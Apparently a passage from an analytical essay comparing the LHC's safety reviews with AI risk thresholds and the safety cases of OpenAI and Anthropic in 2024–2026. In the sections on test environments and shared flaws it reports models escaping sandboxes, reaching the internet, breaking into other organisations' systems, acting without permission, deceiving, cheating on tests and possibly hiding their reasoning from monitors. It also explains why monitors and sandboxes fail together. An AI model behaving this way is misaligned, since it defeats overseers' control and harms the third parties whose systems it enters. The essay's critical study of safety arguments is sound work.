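The potentially vast benefits of AI are the best reason to accept more risk from it than from a collider. But B should include only what people would lose by stopping. Some medical progress could come from less advanced AI, or from specialised systems that never go into general use. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for aging developed this way could considerably delay the best launch date. The benefits would also be worth more to some people than to others. In Bostrom's model, the old and the sick should want an early launch, and in Jones's, the poor should be more willing to gamble than the rich. A single threshold for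 all of humanity hides these conflicts. The collider figures did too, though each person had far less to gain from the collider.

CERN could decide on a particular day whether to circulate the first beams. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence may have no such moment, and may instead arrive through many improvements and gradual adoption. This is safer in that developers can learn from small failures and stop, which is much the same reason Plaga wanted the LHC to raise its energy in steps. But it is also more dangerous, because risks can accumulate while every step looks acceptable compared only with the one before. If each of ten steps carries a 1% risk, the total is almost 10%. A limit on AI risk should therefore cover the whole series of steps.

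Finally, no rival laboratory was about to start its own LHC if CERN held back. An AI company that stops may only leave the work to others. Suppose a developer puts the risk of disaster from its system at 10%, and there is a 90% chance that a rival will go ahead with an equally dangerous one. Stopping then reduces the risk only from 10% to 9%. If the rival is more careless and its system has a 12% chance of disaster, stopping raises the risk to 10.8%. This gives a single company a reason to tolerate more risk, but the rival can reason the same way, and both then go ahead.

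Competition weakens the case for stopping alone, but it does not make a 10% risk more acceptable to the people exposed to it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios. Bostrom warns that a ban might become permanent, or might drive the work into secret programmes or less cooperative countries. He sees more promise in limited arrangements. A company with a lead could use it for extra safety work, though in early 2026 he put such leads at only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the computers were idle. In the example above, an agreement that both developers kept would remove the whole 10% for as long as it lasted.

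## How reliable the safety arguments for AI are, 2024–2026

A ceiling on risk is useful only if someone can show that a system stays below it. CERN tried to do this for the LHC with a public report on a handful of physical mechanisms. AI developers have begun to write safety cases instead, a format that other dangerous industries already use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

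In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write of a system that is "acceptably safe" to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk. Both definitions require a limit on acceptable risk, so a safety argument that sets no limit is incomplete even if all its claims are true.

### What a safety case for AI has to prove

The safety argument for a weak model can simply be that tests show it lacks the ability to do a certain kind of harm. In 2024, AISI thought this inability argument was enough to rule out the most severe risks from the models of the time, such as an irreversible loss of human control. The argument becomes insufficient when a more capable model arrives, which happens every few months. Brookhaven's case against black holes became insufficient in a similar way when theorists considered extra dimensions.

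In 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a hypothetical next stage in which its developers could no longer rule out that a model was able to cause a catastrophe. Nor could they rule out that it was able to deliberately do badly in tests or undermine the systems that monitor it. They would then have to argue that the model would not do harm, or that their safeguards would stop it.

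AISI did not believe anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. The available methods all depended on open scientific questions. Researchers also disagreed about whether a capable model would try to subvert its safeguards and whether people could supervise a system more capable than themselves. AISI wanted developers to look for evidence against safety as well as for it, for example by having a red team try to break the safeguards. But if the red team finds nothing, the developer still needs a separate argument that the team was skilled enough and tried hard enough.

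Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued against waiting for rigour because research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. He wanted companies to adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. This is sensible when the alternative is no safeguards at all. But he also warned against confusing such practices with risk management in mature industries, and early versions of them cannot justify the confidence that people place in an aircraft certificate.

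### OpenAI's guidelines

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published guidelines on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document safety before they continue any such training of their most advanced models. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

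The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three main safeguards. The first is alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers intend. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should track whether it recognises that it is being tested. The second is containment in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep the model from reaching anything outside it. The third is monitoring, with tamper-proof records and alarms that can pause a training run automatically. The guidelines cover only training, so a model that passed would still need a separate safety case before anyone used it.

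The guidelines also call for written dissents, approval by senior leaders, and an account of the remaining risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that doing all this would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried, among other things, that a list of known risks may leave something out. Of these measures, the written dissents are closest to the red team that Calogero wanted for colliders.

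By November OpenAI had linked its safety cases to its computer systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and if that system fails, it refuses all requests. This is an advantage over a collider report, which could not be used to stop anything once the beams were circulating, but it helps only if someone notices the danger in time.

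OpenAI has also shown that its reviews can end in a refusal. In September it withheld a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. John Ellis had called the collider reviews a foregone conclusion, but OpenAI's review evidently was not one. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal business one, since the model would not have served users well. A model that was both dangerous and profitable would be a harder test of OpenAI's reviews.

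### Anthropic's case in three parts

Anthropic publishes a general assessment of its models every three to six months, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unknown "severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour everywhere, rather than only in certain situations as context-dependent misalignment would.

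Anthropic's premises fit fairly well into the three parts that Ord and colleagues distinguished, though the company did not use this scheme itself.

| Part | Premises in Anthropic's case | How they could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Experience with earlier models and with adversarial training experiments is a guide to new models | Abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow |
| Model | The analysis covers the important routes to harm, and tests resemble real use | A route is missing, or AI systems recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes |
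| Calculation | The results of tests and monitoring support the ratings given | A measurement is wrong, or several ratings rely on the same evidence |

Anthropic itself lists sudden change and the AI's ability to recognize tests among the limitations of its safety case. Most of the uncertainty seems to lie in the argument's theory and model. Checking the arithmetic would not reduce that uncertainty, just as it would not have helped at Castle Bravo.

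The way the ratings combine also matters. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" for pervasive misalignment with four lines of evidence, and rates such misalignment "unlikely" on two of them and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that these words mean 20% and 40%, and that each figure is what someone who started from even odds would believe after seeing only that line of evidence. In odds, 20% is 1/4 and 40% is 2/3. If the four lines are independent, the odds multiply:

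1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/36,

which is a probability of about 2.7%. If all four lines reflect the same underlying evidence, the probability stays near 20%. Going from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" therefore depends on how much the lines overlap.

The safety argument depends heavily on this claim, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if unknown pervasive misalignment exists. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would not contain it is about 1% in the independent case and 8% in the other. These are not estimates of the chance of disaster, since a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic. But "low" could describe either figure, and Jones's cut-off for a gamble on AI could fall between them.

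Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers back to the August report for the rating of "low". In November the company kept that rating for a stronger model, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that Anthropic collects a great deal of data and then decides by feel. He wanted the company to state in advance what result would change a rating.

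Even a numerical threshold does not remove the difficulty. Another of Anthropic's assessments depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI development. For Opus 5.5, the company found no sustained doubling. Then METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, just below the threshold, and possibly by as much as 3. METR's figure was for an internal model rather than Mythos 5.2, but Mowshowitz thought the two were close enough in ability that Anthropic's confidence was unjustified.

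### Putting a number on confidence

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to work out how confident one can be in a safety argument. They applied Assurance 2.0, an existing method for judging safety claims, to an argument that a model was unable to help with cyberattacks. The method breaks the main claim into smaller ones until it reaches statements that evidence can support directly. The analyst then estimates how much confidence each statement deserves.

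They found it hard to arrive at numbers, though the attempt itself could improve a safety case. If a conclusion needs eight independent premises, and each has a 95% chance of being true, all eight are true with a probability of only

0.95^8 ≈ 66%.

To be 99% sure of the conclusion, one would have to be almost 99.9% sure of each premise. Few claims about the behaviour of a new AI model deserve that much confidence. A safety case with several separate safeguards can be much more reliable because it does not need all of them to work. Its reliability then depends on whether the safeguards can fail together.

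To make the estimates easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had language models carry out a Delphi exercise, in which a panel normally gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. Other people can rerun such a panel and inspect its reasoning. However, language models learn from much of the same text and may overlook the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. A more practical proposal was to rank objections to a safety case so that developers investigate the most important ones first.

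### Test environments that were not isolated

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that a safeguard they relied on had failed. OpenAI described the first case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but a new model built to work alone for long periods kept trying. During one internal evaluation it got around its sandbox and posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI paused internal use, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

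In July OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. But on 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and gained limited access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

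Anthropic's failure involved an outside partner. According to the company's stock market filing of 26 October, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions indicated that they had no internet access, but the partner had left them connected. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

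| Developer | Date in 2026 | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reported 20 July | A model that meets a restriction will stop |
| OpenAI | July | Sandboxing is enough to contain the most capable models |
| OpenAI | 20 September | The training network has no route to the internet |
| Anthropic | Filing of 26 October | The partner's test environment is offline |

These were all ordinary assumptions. A safety case that treated "the model cannot reach the internet" as fact would have been wrong, however careful the rest of the argument was. It can also be hard to tell afterwards which premise failed. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best explained by the misconfiguration, not by misaligned goals, but later retreated from this. Either an offline environment or a model that recognised a real target and stopped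 would have prevented the intrusions.

People outside the companies cannot calculate a failure rate from such cases because they don't know how many comparable runs there were. Four failures would be a rate of 1% in 400 runs, but one in a million in four million runs. The number of failures is also uncertain. The Anthropic incidents could count as four failures, because four models were involved, or as one, because the same partner's mistake exposed them all. Some failures may also have gone unnoticed, and Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models.

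Incident rates also depend heavily on how an incident is defined. In October, three US agencies published voluntary advice that separates a "control incident" from a near-miss. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an incident requires significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, and actions induced by an attacker do not count. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, by contrast, refers to 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz mentions a figure in the tens of thousands in connection with a motion by Florida's attorney general. For the same number of runs, rates based on these counts could differ by a factor of hundreds.

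A failed premise does not always invalidate a safety case, and neither failure necessarily leads to catastrophe. The intrusions did real harm but did not endanger humanity. They are evidence that containment can fail without a disaster, at least with the models of 2026. They are weaker evidence about more capable models, which might do far more after getting out. The US agencies sensibly concluded that developers should expect agents to find weaknesses frequently and should design their controls accordingly.

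### When one flaw defeats several safeguards

Suppose a developer has three arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. It passed its alignment tests, monitors would catch bad behaviour, and the sandbox would contain it. Each argument has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Now suppose that all three depend on one premise, which has a 3% chance of being false. If it is false, all three fail, so the probability of total failure is at least 3%, thirty times the earlier figure.

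Throughout the table, each argument has a 10% chance of failing, and the shared flaw accounts for 3 percentage points of that. The arguments are otherwise independent.

| Number of arguments | All fail, no shared flaw | All fail, with a 3% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0002% |

Once a developer has two safety arguments that rest on the same premise, adding more of them achieves almost nothing. Improving each argument also helps little if the shared flaw remains. The developer has to test the shared premise or find an argument that does not need it.

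Safety arguments for AI may share the premise that models behave in tests as they do in use. OpenAI has written that test conditions and real-world conditions "will never perfectly match". According to a press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can already tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability, though cheating on a test does not by itself show that a model hides what it would do elsewhere.

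This premise affects all three arguments. Alignment tests depend on it, and so do monitors if developers measure how well they work on misbehaviour produced in tests. Even containment depends on it to some extent, because OpenAI checks its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. If those models held back, a weak sandbox would appear secure.

Another shared premise is that a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. Monitors often read this reasoning for signs of bad intent, and developers may use it to judge whether a model has recognised a test. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats claims by unnamed sources that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations. Anonymous claims are weak evidence, but OpenAI evidently takes the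 problem seriously, since it evaluates how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

Unlike people who test AI models, the LHC reviewers did not have to worry that what they were studying would behave differently during a test. They also had evidence from white dwarfs that did not depend on the quantum theory behind their other arguments. The nearest equivalent for AI is a physical barrier, such as a computer cluster with no internet connection. Its strength should not depend on the model's honesty, but people can still build it incorrectly, as happened in the incidents of 2026.

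### Outside evaluators

Once CERN's panel had approved the safety report, anyone with the training could repeat the published calculations. The people who check AI safety arguments may be more independent of the developer than CERN's panel was of CERN, but outsiders usually see much less of what they checked.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of Anthropic's August report. It describes itself as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's review. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. METR's willingness to criticise gives that agreement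 some weight, but reviewers who see only the finished argument cannot easily discover what it leaves out.

Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. This review could catch inconsistencies, but it is hardly independent, because Claude is the model family being assessed. Anthropic acknowledges in its stock market filing that AI systems assigned to assess other models have sometimes misbehaved.

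In September 2026 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the agreements to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

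According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim is critical because if monitors can't detect such reasoning, finding no attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none.

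OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

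These investigations are useful, but they fall short of the pledge. The evaluators cannot see OpenAI's internal messages, can speak only to certain staff, and are not assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy to hide problems. They may have a grievance, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access.

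The government is no more open. A columnist in Semafor's *View* reports that the White House does not plan to publish its framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of new models. He sees some reason for secrecy, because the assessments could reveal methods of attack. But secrecy also prevents the public from finding mistakes like the one Kent found in the published Brookhaven report.

### Reasons for going ahead

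Developers do not claim that their safety cases are as strong as CERN's. They justify continuing partly by arguing that stopping has risks too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument works only if the new model reduces the danger from other AI by more than the danger it adds, and a safety case would have to show this.

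Developers also point to benefits that AI has already brought. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, describes how Claude helped teams respond to an Ebola outbreak and find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. These benefits are valuable, but they come from existing models, so a pause in training more capable ones would not remove them.

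Competition is another reason. OpenAI says it lost ground to rivals when it paused in September, and on 30 November it proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit. The first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has released, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

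Some critics doubt that written rules are enough. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, and that new rules would not be sufficient without a change of culture. A safety case depends on people reporting bad news and managers acting on it, which outsiders can judge less easily than they can judge a calculation.

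Others object to where the burden of proof lies. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes in his article on GPT-6.1 Astra, thought OpenAI was assuming that training must happen and then trying to minimise incidents. He thought a company should not train unless it can first guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were limited and the company could pay for it, but not if it might be unlimited. A developer can compensate a business whose servers its agents have broken into, but no payment could make up for a permanent loss of control.
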